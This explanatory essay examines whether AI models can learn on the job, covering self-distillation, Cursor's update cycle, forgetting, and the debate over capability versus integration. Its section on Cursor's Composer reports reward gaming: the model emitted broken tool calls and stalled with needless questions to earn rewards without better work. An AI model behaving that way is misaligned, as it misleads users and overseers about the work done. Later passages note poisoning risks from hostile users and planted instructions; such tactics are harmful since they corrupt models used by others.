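Patel's editor learned timing by cutting videos and finding out what people thought of them. If notes can't convey that kind of skill, the obvious alternative is to train the model on its own work, so that corrections change its weights. Developers routinely change weights before release, but changing them afterwards, from one manager's comments, is much harder.

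### What would happen to one correction

Suppose the wholesaler's software ran a training step every time the manager corrected a report. This step, called a gradient update, would adjust each of the model's weights slightly in the direction that makes the wanted output more likely. One step on "leave out the Canadian shipments" would barely affect the November report. A hundred steps on the same sentence might fix it, but they might also make the model leave Canada out of the freight report, because the sentence doesn't specify where the correction applies. Developers normally avoid this by training on many varied examples, so that the updates reinforce what the examples have in common while the effects of their peculiarities cancel out.

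People need far fewer examples than models do. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person who hears and sees 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is the high end of his range. At the low end, ten trillion tokens, the difference would still be 50,000-fold.

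Larger models learn more from the same data, so one might hope to close the gap by building bigger ones. Patel tests this hope with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to several hundred training runs:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Making the model infinitely large removes only the middle term. If the model started with the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, the middle term was $\beta/\alpha$ times the last one. The infinite model could then reach the same error with less data, by a factor of

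$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5$$

for the published values $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Patel puts it at about ten. Either way, size alone can't make up a factor of 50,000.

Patel doubts that a head start from evolution explains the gap, because the human genome is only three gigabytes, too small to hold anything like a trained model's weights. He also points out that the gap persists after pre-training. An educated adult can pick up a new programming language without a hundred professors to teach them, whereas developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill and then have the model attempt every practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

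Another obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which happens because a network stores many pieces of knowledge in the same weights. Transformer explains that the brain seems to limit forgetting by recording new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Developers get some of this protection by mixing old training material with the new. They can also train a LoRA adapter, which Transformer compares to a sticky note in a cookbook. Sticky notes work for changing a recipe, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take so many that it would be impractical.

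Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, has a more basic worry, according to the website of Baseten, a company that trains and runs models for other firms. In his account, a memory works like a pointer to a pattern spread over many neurons. If later learning changes the pattern, the pointer may lead to something else, even though the memory itself has not changed.

A shared model that learned from every conversation would also learn from hostile users, who could easily train it to be racist. The developer would have to test each new version before releasing it to customers.

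Giving each customer a private copy would contain the harm but raise the cost. Chips run a model efficiently only when they process many conversations with the same weights at once. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to run efficiently, and suggests that one person with private weights might use computing power a hundred times less efficiently. A large bank could keep that many agents busy, but the wholesaler couldn't. Adapters would help, since customers could share the main weights and differ only in the small additions.

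### A ratio of 35 million

Patel's best-known number on this subject is in a footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he compares how much a model stores for each token it reads in the context window with how much it stores for each token of training.

When a model reads a token, it computes a set of numbers and keeps them in memory so that it can refer back to that token later. Engineers call this store the KV cache. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, it grows by 320 kilobytes per token, or about 2.6 million bits. Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, and each weight takes up 16 bits, so training left room for an average of

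$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9} \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075$$

bits per token. Dividing 2.6 million by 0.075 gives about 35 million.

The calculation does show that keeping experience in the context window takes a lot of memory. After about 430,000 tokens, the cache takes up as much memory as all the model's weights, and a year of office work would run to far more tokens than that. Patel concludes that a model can't accumulate context forever and that what it learns has to end up in the weights. He also mentions designs that shrink the cache, and doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle.

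But the ratio measures storage, so it doesn't mean that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in context. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify a token, and the cache uses about 150,000 times that. The software could delete the extra numbers and compute them again from the text, but keeping them saves time.

The figure for training is also an average, and it depends on when Meta stopped. Had Meta gone on to 30 trillion tokens, the ratio would have doubled to 70 million, although the model would presumably have learned more. If the model were fine-tuned on a correction of 1,000 tokens, the same weights would have more than a billion bits for each of those tokens, far more than the cache has. The hard part is choosing which few of those bits to change, so when the model fails to learn a correction, lack of room can't be the reason.

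Storing less may even be an advantage. Patel suggests that people form general ideas partly because they forget details, and that people don't get better at a job by memorizing a transcript of every working day.

### Teaching the job before release

If a model can't learn a job from the employer, its developer can try to teach it the job in advance. AI companies pay specialists to write worked examples and buy practice environments where a model learns to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel.

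In December 2025 Patel argued that this spending conflicts with the view that human-like AI is coming soon. If models will shortly learn on the job by themselves, there is no point in training them to use Excel now, and if they won't, human-like AI isn't close.

He illustrated this with a dinner conversation. A biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that classifying images is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel didn't dispute that, but he objected that the model would have to learn what macrophages look like on slides prepared the way this particular laboratory prepares them. The next laboratory would need another round of training, and so would the biologist's next small task.

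The natural reply is that common skills are cheaper to teach once, even to a model that could learn them at work. If teaching a model Excel cost $50 million and people then used the skill in a billion sessions, the training would cost five cents a session. If training a model on one laboratory's slides cost $20,000 and the laboratory had 400 to classify, it would cost $50 a slide.

Patel had anticipated this reply and accepted it for browsers and other common tools. By June 2026 he was giving it more weight. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he says that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make money, because they spread the cost over many uses. By contrast, a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would be close to retirement when they finished, and could then work on only one project at a time.

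This answers only half of the dilemma. Training a model in advance would make sense whether or not it could also learn on the job, much as universities teach accounting even though every firm keeps its books differently. But developers probably wouldn't pay for so many narrow skills if they expected a model that learns like a person to arrive within months. They might still pay for them if they expected one in three years, since they would need products to sell in the meantime.

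One reader replied to Patel that deployed copies of a model could learn together. If tens of thousands of copies kept needing a skill they lacked, they could collect examples, build a practice environment and train the next version on it. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still finish sooner, because they would gather it in parallel. The reader acknowledged that some experience can't be gathered this way, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. The laboratory's slides present the same problem on a smaller scale, because there is only one set of them.

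### Work that happens once

Patel generalized this limit in his June essay. Developers usually ask whether a program can check the result of a task. He thinks it matters just as much whether the task is "grindable", meaning that the model can attempt it repeatedly from an identical starting point. He used this to explain models' slow progress at using websites.

Imitation websites may solve that case, but winning an election is harder to train for. A campaign makes thousands of decisions and gets a single result for all of them, months later. A training algorithm would find out which decisions helped by comparing many campaigns that differed in only a few respects, but the next election has different candidates and issues. Patel says the same about court cases, trading and building a business.

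Some of the work on the wholesaler's report can be repeated for training. A model could total the September spreadsheet a thousand times, and a program could check every total. But what the directors do after reading the report happens only once, so the model can't practice on it in the same way.

Developers are betting that enough practice on repeatable tasks will produce an agent that can also handle tasks that can't be repeated. If they are right, such an agent could have entered Texas politics in 1948 and given Lyndon Johnson advice on winning his Senate race that was better than his own judgment. Patel treats this as an open question, but he is doubtful, partly because Dario Amodei told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to work with long ones. If training doesn't carry over even from short contexts to long ones, it may not carry over from office exercises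 to founding a company. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and one sentence about context length is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

### Five hours from use to update

Patel estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for customers, and that work does almost nothing to improve the models. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, does learn from this work. Its Tab model gets more than 400 million requests a day, all for the same task of suggesting a programmer's next edit, and it learns from which suggestions people accept.

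Cursor does something similar with Composer, its programming agent. It collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and uses those to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its own tests and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

The measured benefits are small. According to daily.dev, a site that summarizes programming news, users of Composer 1.5 kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3% less. The model also learned to earn better rewards without doing better work. It produced broken tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and put off edits by asking needless questions. This is a problem for training a model to ask useful questions, such as one about the Canadian branch, because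 a reward based on users' reactions may not distinguish a useful question from stalling.

Pooled updates teach a model what its users have in common. The wholesaler's correction would be one among millions and would probably have no effect. If it did, the effect would be wrong for a firm with real customers in Canada.

### The model as its own teacher

The method that Patel finds most promising for individual lessons is on-policy self-distillation. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here the student and the teacher are the same model, and the teacher just has more in its context window. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it produced itself. For the wholesaler, it would work like this:

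1. At the end of a long session, the context window holds the old reports and the manager's corrections. Call this material $c$.
2. The software gives a task $x$, such as a sales report, to a copy of the model without $c$. This copy is the student, and it writes a report $y$.
3. The software runs the student's report past the teacher, which has $c$ in its window, and records how likely the teacher finds each possible next token at every point.
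4. Wherever the two disagree, training shifts the weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The software repeats this with other tasks, until the model without $c$ writes much as it did with $c$.

In symbols, training reduces

$$\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities for the next token, $\pi_{\bar\theta}$ gives the teacher's, $y_{<t}$ is the report so far, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. Suppose the student has written "Total sales were $2." and gives the next digit a 90% chance of being 3. The teacher has seen the correction and gives 94% to the digit 1. The update will be large there and close to nothing at the many points where both agree.

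No program has to check the report, so the method could work for tasks that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't be used for. It also provides feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning may give a single score for the whole attempt. Unlike the crudest form of fine-tuning, it doesn't train the model to reproduce the session word for word.

This method depends on the teacher. If the model misread the manager's rule during the session, training will make the misreading permanent. Patel also notes that once the student makes an error, the rest of its text follows from it, so the teacher's assessment of that text is of little use. One proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the text from the error onward.

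The published results are encouraging. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher expert demonstrations. Their method learned new tasks better than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot much less, and a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on programming problems, then tested it in areas including instruction following and general knowledge. Self-distillation balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant for mathematics in which the teacher sees the correct answer, which an employer often couldn't supply.

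Cursor also used the method in a product, Composer 2.5. During training, it updated the model toward the probabilities the model gave after seeing written feedback on a particular turn. Cursor used this to improve behaviors such as coding style and communication. But Cursor did this training for all users, so it doesn't show that the method can teach a model one firm's corrections month after month.

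### Practice in a simulation

Patel's more speculative idea is that a model could learn more from limited experience by rehearsing. It would write a simulation of its workplace, try different approaches there, and train its weights on what works. Patel calls this dreaming, but it is unrelated to the Anthropic feature of that name.

His precedent is EfficientZero, a system that plays Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice who had practiced for the same time. But it plays dozens of imagined steps for every step in the real game, so it is more sample-efficient than a person only if the imagined steps aren't counted.

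An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. If the wholesaler's model built its own practice spreadsheets before anyone told it about the Canadian branch, the simulation would reward it for reporting $2.31 million. Practice could make the model faster and more reliable at applying rules it already has, but it can't supply a fact that only the manager knows.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In their view, the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a learner has to keep correcting itself from real experience. Cursor's practice suggests a middle way. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and Cursor built some of them from real code and tests, for instance by having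 an agent delete a feature from a working codebase.

### Networks designed to keep learning

Other researchers want to change the network itself. Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger model. During use, the larger model's weights stay fixed, while the small network's weights change whenever the input is surprising. Google followed this in November 2025 with Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, did better than standard designs on several benchmarks.

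HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, though, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the design was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". HOPE's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that it would be enough.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a newer experiment with a much larger model. Jiajun Fan and colleagues built a language model that adjusts its own weights, and had to work out how to choose which of the 27 billion to change. In a test, the model repaired a deliberately broken version of itself, and larger models did better. Downes thinks people may later see Fan's paper as a turning point. Choosing the right weights is the central problem, but repairing damage restores something the network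 could do before, and an employer needs the model to add something new.

### After several hundred updates

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, warned about forgetting after several hundred small updates. His warning covers both fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, according to Zhang Yaqi's report of the September 2026 discussion hosted by Patel.

This conflicts with what Patel had written in June, when he expected self-distillation to share reinforcement learning's main advantage of changing the model no more than necessary. O'Neill attributes that advantage only to reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues' results don't settle the matter, because a model could learn several skills in a row without degrading and still degrade after hundreds of small updates. A firm that trained its model every working day would reach 300 updates in about fourteen months. *Prosaic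 Continual Learning*, an online essay, similarly describes training during use as usually resulting in either forgetting or very small updates.

In the same discussion, Millidge described a basic tension between learning new things and keeping old ones. If a developer keeps training the same base model, improvement eventually levels off, which is why companies repeatedly start again with new ones. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed out a different problem, that models trained with reinforcement learning write less varied stories and keep returning to the same themes and character names. All three expected the release cycle to shorten from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point they would call the problem solved.

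Sutton disagrees about how hard forgetting is to fix. He calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and colleagues developed. The algorithm keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units so they can learn afresh. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, which Sutton co-wrote with Dohare, argues that standard networks learn more and more slowly when training never stops, and that better algorithms "are not hard to find".

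Fixing the slowdown in learning may not fix forgetting, or vice versa. A network with plenty of fresh units could still overwrite the Canadian rule. Sutton's larger plan addresses forgetting more directly. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, describes a system in which every part keeps learning and each weight has its own learned step size. In principle, weights that hold something valuable could then change slowly while others change fast. The abstract gives no results.

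Sutton and O'Neill can both be right, since O'Neill is describing today's methods on today's language models. Sutton doesn't expect those models to learn on the job. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* sums up his position as saying that learning on the job needs a new architecture, which would make the present approach obsolete. For a firm choosing software in 2026, O'Neill's experience is the more useful guide. Another idea would build on language models' strengths. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* tests whether a model that can tell from context which task it is doing can confine its weight updates to that task.

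### Predictions for 2026

In August 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel thought an AI company would probably release something in 2026 that it called continual learning, and that this would be real progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

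With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong, at least if a satisfying solution means that a model learns a job the way an employee does. In August, Patel still wrote about continual learning as a future development. In September, O'Neill described how it fails, and in late November Patel held that models lacked basic learning abilities.

The best system in Continual Learning Bench captured only about a quarter of the improvement available from experience. This weakens an answer Douglas could give, that a user doesn't care where a lesson is stored and that models with long context windows and memory files learn well enough. The result is from models released by April, and newer ones may do better.

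Amodei's remark is harder to judge because it has no date or definition, though the research on self-distillation gives it some support. Patel's forecast has held up best so far. Companies shipped better memory features, and Cursor shipped a model whose weights change several times a day, though Cursor calls this real-time reinforcement learning and applies each update to all users at once.

### Which model did the testers examine?

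If one of these methods succeeds, models will keep changing after testing, while people use them. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that for a model that keeps learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". Chan makes the same point about alignment methods, many of which assume a single, unchanging model.

Patel proposes replacing the single large examination before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a developer could produce about 430 versions in a 90-day quarter, and a quarterly inspection would examine only one of them. Developers would therefore also need to test every version automatically, as Cursor already does. Such tests are good at detecting that a model has lost a skill, but they are less likely to detect a new bad habit that nobody thought to test for,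 or a hidden instruction that a malicious user planted through many ordinary-looking sessions.

Keeping separate weights for each customer would multiply the work of testing. If two wholesalers bought the same model in January and each trained it on their own corrections, they would have different models by June, and testing one would reveal little about the other. A published benchmark score would apply only to the model they both started with. If one wholesaler found in June that its model had learned something harmful in March, it could go back to a copy saved in February, but it would also lose everything useful the model had learned since then.

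## Whether the limit lies in the model or in its integration

A wholesaler can train a model on its own corrections, which changes the model, or it can open its contract files to the model or keep a page of notes for it, which changes only the firm's setup. People disagree about whether models lack an ability or firms haven't yet integrated them properly, and this distinction suggests a test. A firm could improve only the setup, then only the model, and see which change gets the work done.

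### Changing one thing at a time

Let $V(M,F)$ be how well a piece of work goes with model $M$ in a firm arranged as $F$, where $F$ covers the model's access, its tools and how people divide the work with it. Start with an old model $M_0$ in the present arrangement $F_0$, and compare a newer model $M_1$ and a better arrangement $F_1$:

$$I = V(M_0,F_1)-V(M_0,F_0) \qquad\qquad C = V(M_1,F_0)-V(M_0,F_0)$$

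$I$ is the gain from integrating the old model better, and $C$ is the gain from using a better model without changing the integration. If the limit lies mostly in integration, $I$ should be large and keep growing as the firm gets used to the model, while $C$ should be small because a better model would still lack the same access. If the limit lies mostly in the model's capability, $I$ should level off early and $C$ should be large.

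Upgrading the model and giving it access to more context can each help a lot if either is enough on its own, but each will help little or not at all alone if the work requires both. For example, the old model might never compare a wholesaler's past spreadsheets with its reports, even with access to them, and the new model can't compare them without access. If only the new model with access discovered a rule about Canadian shipments, it would be pointless to argue about which change had been missing.

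A locked database is about as clear an integration problem as one could find. For example, a restaurant chain might ask a wholesaler for a price on twelve fryers when the chain's negotiated discount is in contract files that the wholesaler's AI model can't open. Once the finance department grants access, the same model can look up the discount and quote correctly. A newer model without access can only guess or ask someone in finance. But it also matters why finance locked the files. If it was afraid that the model would quote one chain's discount to another, it might grant access to a model it could trust to keep them separate.

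An unwritten customer preference is a less clear case. Suppose a hotel's chef rejects any substitute for an out-of-stock oven unless someone phones first, and only one salesperson knows this. The wholesaler could ask its salespeople to write down every such preference. At ten minutes for each of 900 regular customers, this would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, and somebody would have to keep the list current. The old model could then follow the list. Alternatively, with no other change at the firm, a newer model might detect that the hotel has returned all three substitutes it was sent, and check before sending a fourth. In this case, the two sides mostly disagree about whether the salespeople or the model should identify the preference.

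The capability side's argument is strongest for judgment that takes months of practice, such as the salesperson's ability to hear that a restaurant is about to stop paying. If the wholesaler gave the old model recordings of calls, payment records and a checklist, capability advocates would expect it to still be much worse than the salesperson a year later. In the memory experiments, similarly, notes seldom gave models a skill they lacked. Capability advocates would expect a model that learned from each customer's later payments to catch up without any new arrangement.

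Proponents of the integration view have a better answer than the checklist, which is that the firm could stop relying on the salesperson's judgment. If the wholesaler required a deposit from every restaurant, it would no longer matter much whether the model can imitate the salesperson. The wholesaler would lose some customers, so the fair comparison is between its sales and bad debts under each arrangement.

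### The argument from skilled newcomers

In his December 2025 essay, Patel tries to settle the matter more quickly, without an experiment. He calls slow diffusion a "cope for missing capabilities" and quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately if new technologies take so long. Byrnes says artificial general intelligence will be able to do whatever these immigrants do to integrate.

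With the steps Patel adds, the argument goes:

1. Able immigrants and new hires become useful quickly, in firms that nobody rebuilt for them.
2. An AI with the same abilities would become useful at least as quickly.
3. Firms would want such an AI, because they already spend tens of trillions of dollars a year on the wages of knowledge workers.
4. AI has not spread through firms at anything like that speed.

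Therefore, present AI lacks some of the abilities that able newcomers have.

Patel gives several reasons for premise 2. An AI could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes and acquire skills that the firm's other AI workers had already learned. Employers also can't easily tell good job candidates from bad ones, and hiring mistakes are expensive. A firm could avoid this problem with AI by starting another copy of a model it had already tested.

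Byrnes's *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) makes a forecast about future systems. It defines AGI as something that can found and run companies and learn new skills, and says that it doesn't exist. Byrnes writes that a language model told to start a business and run it for years would "crash and burn". Patel applies the same reasoning in reverse, inferring from slow adoption that an ability is missing. The logic is valid, but it doesn't show whether the missing ability is learning on the job, reliability, or skill at using a web browser, or something else.

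### Whether newcomers are a fair comparison

Premise 1 had already met resistance in the comments on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, a 2024 essay that compares AI with the steam engine. One commenter suggested that AI would take decades to integrate if it were like a new technology, but years, months or even weeks if it were like an educated immigrant. Another doubted that the median immigrant integrates that fast, because plenty of people can pick up odd jobs but it is very unusual to arrive and soon oversee an important desk at JP Morgan. A third pointed out that most people have to eat, so they find work of some kind.

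The argument depends only on the able newcomers, though, and it still holds if they take a while. According to figures in the MIT Sloan Management Review article, a professional hire takes about 20 weeks to become fully productive, which is slower than "immediately" but far short of decades.

A more serious objection is that firms design onboarding for people. On the first morning, the wholesaler's new hire gets a login, a desk near the manager, a list of whom to ask about what, and permission to spend small amounts of money, while the model gets a spreadsheet and a text box. In the newcomer argument, then, both the worker and the working conditions differ. To compare ability alone, we would have to give the model what the new hire gets, or give the new hire only the spreadsheet and text box.

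Patel could reply that most of this takes little effort. Many people do their whole job remotely through a login and a chat program, and a firm could set up the same for a model in an afternoon. If that were all a firm needed to get an excellent worker, few firms would wait long to do it. ORGWorld, the simulated company, comes close to testing this, since it gave every model the same handbook, systems and colleagues. The best model passed most of its days and most other models failed the great majority, so the choice of model made a large difference even when the setup was the same.

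A firm can give a model a login more easily than it can give it colleagues' patience or a manager's trust. People put up with a new hire's repeated questions partly because they expect the person to become a useful coworker within months. They have less reason to be patient with a model that will need the same answers again next month. If so, poor integration is partly a result of poor learning, and a firm that seems slow to adopt AI may just be making a sensible investment decision.

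One objection to the contrast between people and technologies is that hiring is also slow. Firms hire a few people at a time, to fill vacancies they have planned and budgeted for. Nobody has seen firms take on a hundred million able workers in a year, so we don't know how quickly they could absorb that many. Patel agrees that hiring is difficult but sees this as an advantage for AI, because copies of a tested model don't need to be interviewed.

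Where the limit lies depends on whether a test of one copy predicts how the next will behave. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. A firm could use the consistent agent for the tasks it can do. But an agent with a 70% chance of getting each monthly report right would get all twelve right in only $0.7^{12}$, or about 1.4%, of years. A human hire who had done the report correctly in October and November would be much more likely than that agent to get it right in December.

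Premise 4 is also imprecise. Patel writes that AI companies' revenue is four orders of magnitude too low for models with human-level ability. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, four orders of magnitude less would be $3 billion. Sam Altman had said the month before that OpenAI alone would end 2025 with annualized revenue above $20 billion, so the difference was closer to three orders of magnitude, which is still a gap of about a thousandfold.

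Revenue is a poor measure of work done, however, because AI can be cheap. If models did a tenth of that $30 trillion of work and charged 1% of the human wage, they would earn

$$\$30\text{ trillion} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = \$30\text{ billion}$$

Low revenue alone can't rule out that models were doing a tenth of all knowledge work in 2025, though nobody thinks they were. Competition between AI companies should keep pushing prices down.

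Patel also says the absence of trillions in revenue shows that his earlier definition of AGI was too narrow. He says that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. It is reasonable to learn from a failed prediction, but if we judge a model's ability by what firms pay for it, we will always attribute slow adoption to missing ability, even when the cause is bad integration.

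Evidence of slow adoption is also out of date by the time anyone can measure it. A newly hired professional takes 20 weeks on average to become fully productive, so one hired on the day in November 2026 when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 would reach that point at the end of March 2027. Firms' use of AI when Patel wrote his essay is evidence about the models of 2025, and it is too early to say that adoption of the newest models has been slow.

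### Electric motors in steam-powered factories

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best case for the integration side. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they start from the claim that benchmarks measure progress in methods, which people mistake for progress in applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam gives too much weight to legal knowledge and too little to practical skills that are hard to test on a computer.

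Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a model to its economic effects into four stages. Developers improve the model, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with those products, and finally organizations change their structure. In his keynote, Narayanan uses software as an example. The products are coding agents, which users at first let write code unsupervised. Users then learned that this doesn't work well for serious software and began to direct and check the agents. The structural change hasn't really started, and Narayanan expects it to take decades. Firms might, for example, stop buying software made for millions of customers and have their own written for each team.

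Narayanan thinks the idea of a "drop-in" AI worker repeats a mistake that factory owners made with electricity. A large steam engine used to drive every machine in a factory through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with an electric power source, left everything else as it was, and gained little. Larger gains came about 40 years later, after factories had put a motor wherever they needed power and rearranged the machines to suit the flow of work.

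Teaching a model to write the wholesaler's monthly sales report would be like attaching an electric motor to the old shafts. The firm produces a two-page report once a month because an employee needs a day to write it. With a model, directors could ask about sales whenever they liked, and the firm might drop the report. It would then have to build the rule about Canadian shipments into the data, since no manager would be there to remove those shipments.

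In terms of the test, Narayanan and Kapoor predict a small $C$. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) states that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to diffusion, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how convincing anyone finds their view. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence from inside firms could count against them.

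They also distinguish access to a capability from use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. GPT-5 then added a switch that chose the right model automatically, which dramatically increased use of the thinking models. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* make a similar point about work. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old now, and the low usage could equally mean that people had tried the tools and found them inadequate.

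*Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, draws from it the further claim that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. If so, slow integration would also slow the development of models. People who expect faster progress answer that developers can teach some skills, such as programming, in the laboratory, and that a superhuman programmer might have learned enough about planning and carrying out work to advance quickly in other areas. Patel doubts a similar bet on repeatable practice, so he partly agrees with the integration side on this point.

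### Eight times the code, 30% more releases

In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor applied their framework to software engineering, the occupation where AI had gone furthest. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they describe the work as a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver it by testing it, integrating it and answering for the result. AI has compressed the middle layer, writing the code. People still do the outer two, which depend on a deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings.

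Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code written but only 30% more releases. Narayanan said in his keynote that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of an engineer's work. If agents did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, a team could make $1/(1-\frac{1}{3}) = 1.5$ times as many releases. The 30% increase is well below this 50% limit, so the result is consistent with the sandwich.

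These figures also fit other explanations. New code grew eightfold while releases grew 30%, so each release had about six times as much new code behind it. Releases may have become bigger and more useful, in which case 30% understates the gain, or much of the code may have been padding or soon thrown away. In SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that open-source developers chose to share, only 44% of the agents' code survived into what the developers saved.

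Neither study shows why people still do the outer parts of the work. Deciding what to build could remain a bottleneck because a firm wants a person to decide, or because the model doesn't know enough about the business to decide well. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the reason is not a limit on capability. Patel would say that the same engineers are still there because they have learned things about the firm that the model can't learn. Both sides say that people contribute organizational context, but they disagree about whether a better model could acquire it.

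SWE-chat provides limited evidence that AI could acquire some of the missing context. Developers most often asked the agent to help them understand existing code (19% of requests), ahead of writing new code (13%). The agents were therefore supplying part of the understanding that the sandwich assigns to people. However, this covers only what is in the code, and the developers were self-selected.

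Narayanan and Kapoor answer that firms will delegate more decisions to models as they improve, but that any decision every competitor can delegate stops being an advantage, so people will move on to harder ones. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), Narayanan says that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough, and that people will keep what economists call interstitial tasks, which lack a precise specification and may include working out what to do next. The new hire's suspicion about the stock report is an example, since nobody had asked for it. Narayanan would keep such work with people because of the danger of "unknown unknowns". This is a prediction about what firms will choose, and they might choose differently if a model spotted faults in stock reports more often than people did.

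The two researchers also concede a good deal to the view that the limit lies in the model. They say AI is currently so unreliable that a team that shipped important code without understanding it would risk its own existence. Narayanan's keynote reports that, in measurements of models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes consistency, coping with small changes and detecting when a task has gone wrong. He suggests that firms that have had little success with AI may know something about its limits that the AI industry doesn't.

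Careful checking can make up for some unreliability, but a model that often makes errors it doesn't detect is still not capable enough. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes work. So firms that keep a person in charge of a general agent may be responding correctly to the limits of current models. Liability and regulation would give some of them reason to do so even if the model were perfect.

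### What firms have found

The most quoted study of companies is *The GenAI Divide*, which MIT's Project NANDA published in July 2025. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They concluded that 95% of organizations were getting no measurable return from generative AI. They mostly blamed tools that don't retain feedback, adapt to context or improve over time, which is close to Patel's complaint.

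One lawyer who was interviewed worked at a firm that had spent $50,000 on a specialized contract tool. The lawyer preferred to draft with ChatGPT, which was easier to steer, but wouldn't use it for the most important contracts because it didn't retain clients' preferences and repeated mistakes the lawyer had already corrected.

The 95% figure is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. According to the study, 60% of organizations had looked into custom or task-specific AI tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% therefore include organizations that never tried such a tool. Among those that ran a pilot, the success rate was 25%. The researchers relied on users' and executives' own reports of success, and recruited many respondents at industry conferences. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for networks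 of AI agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion that firms need agents with better memory.

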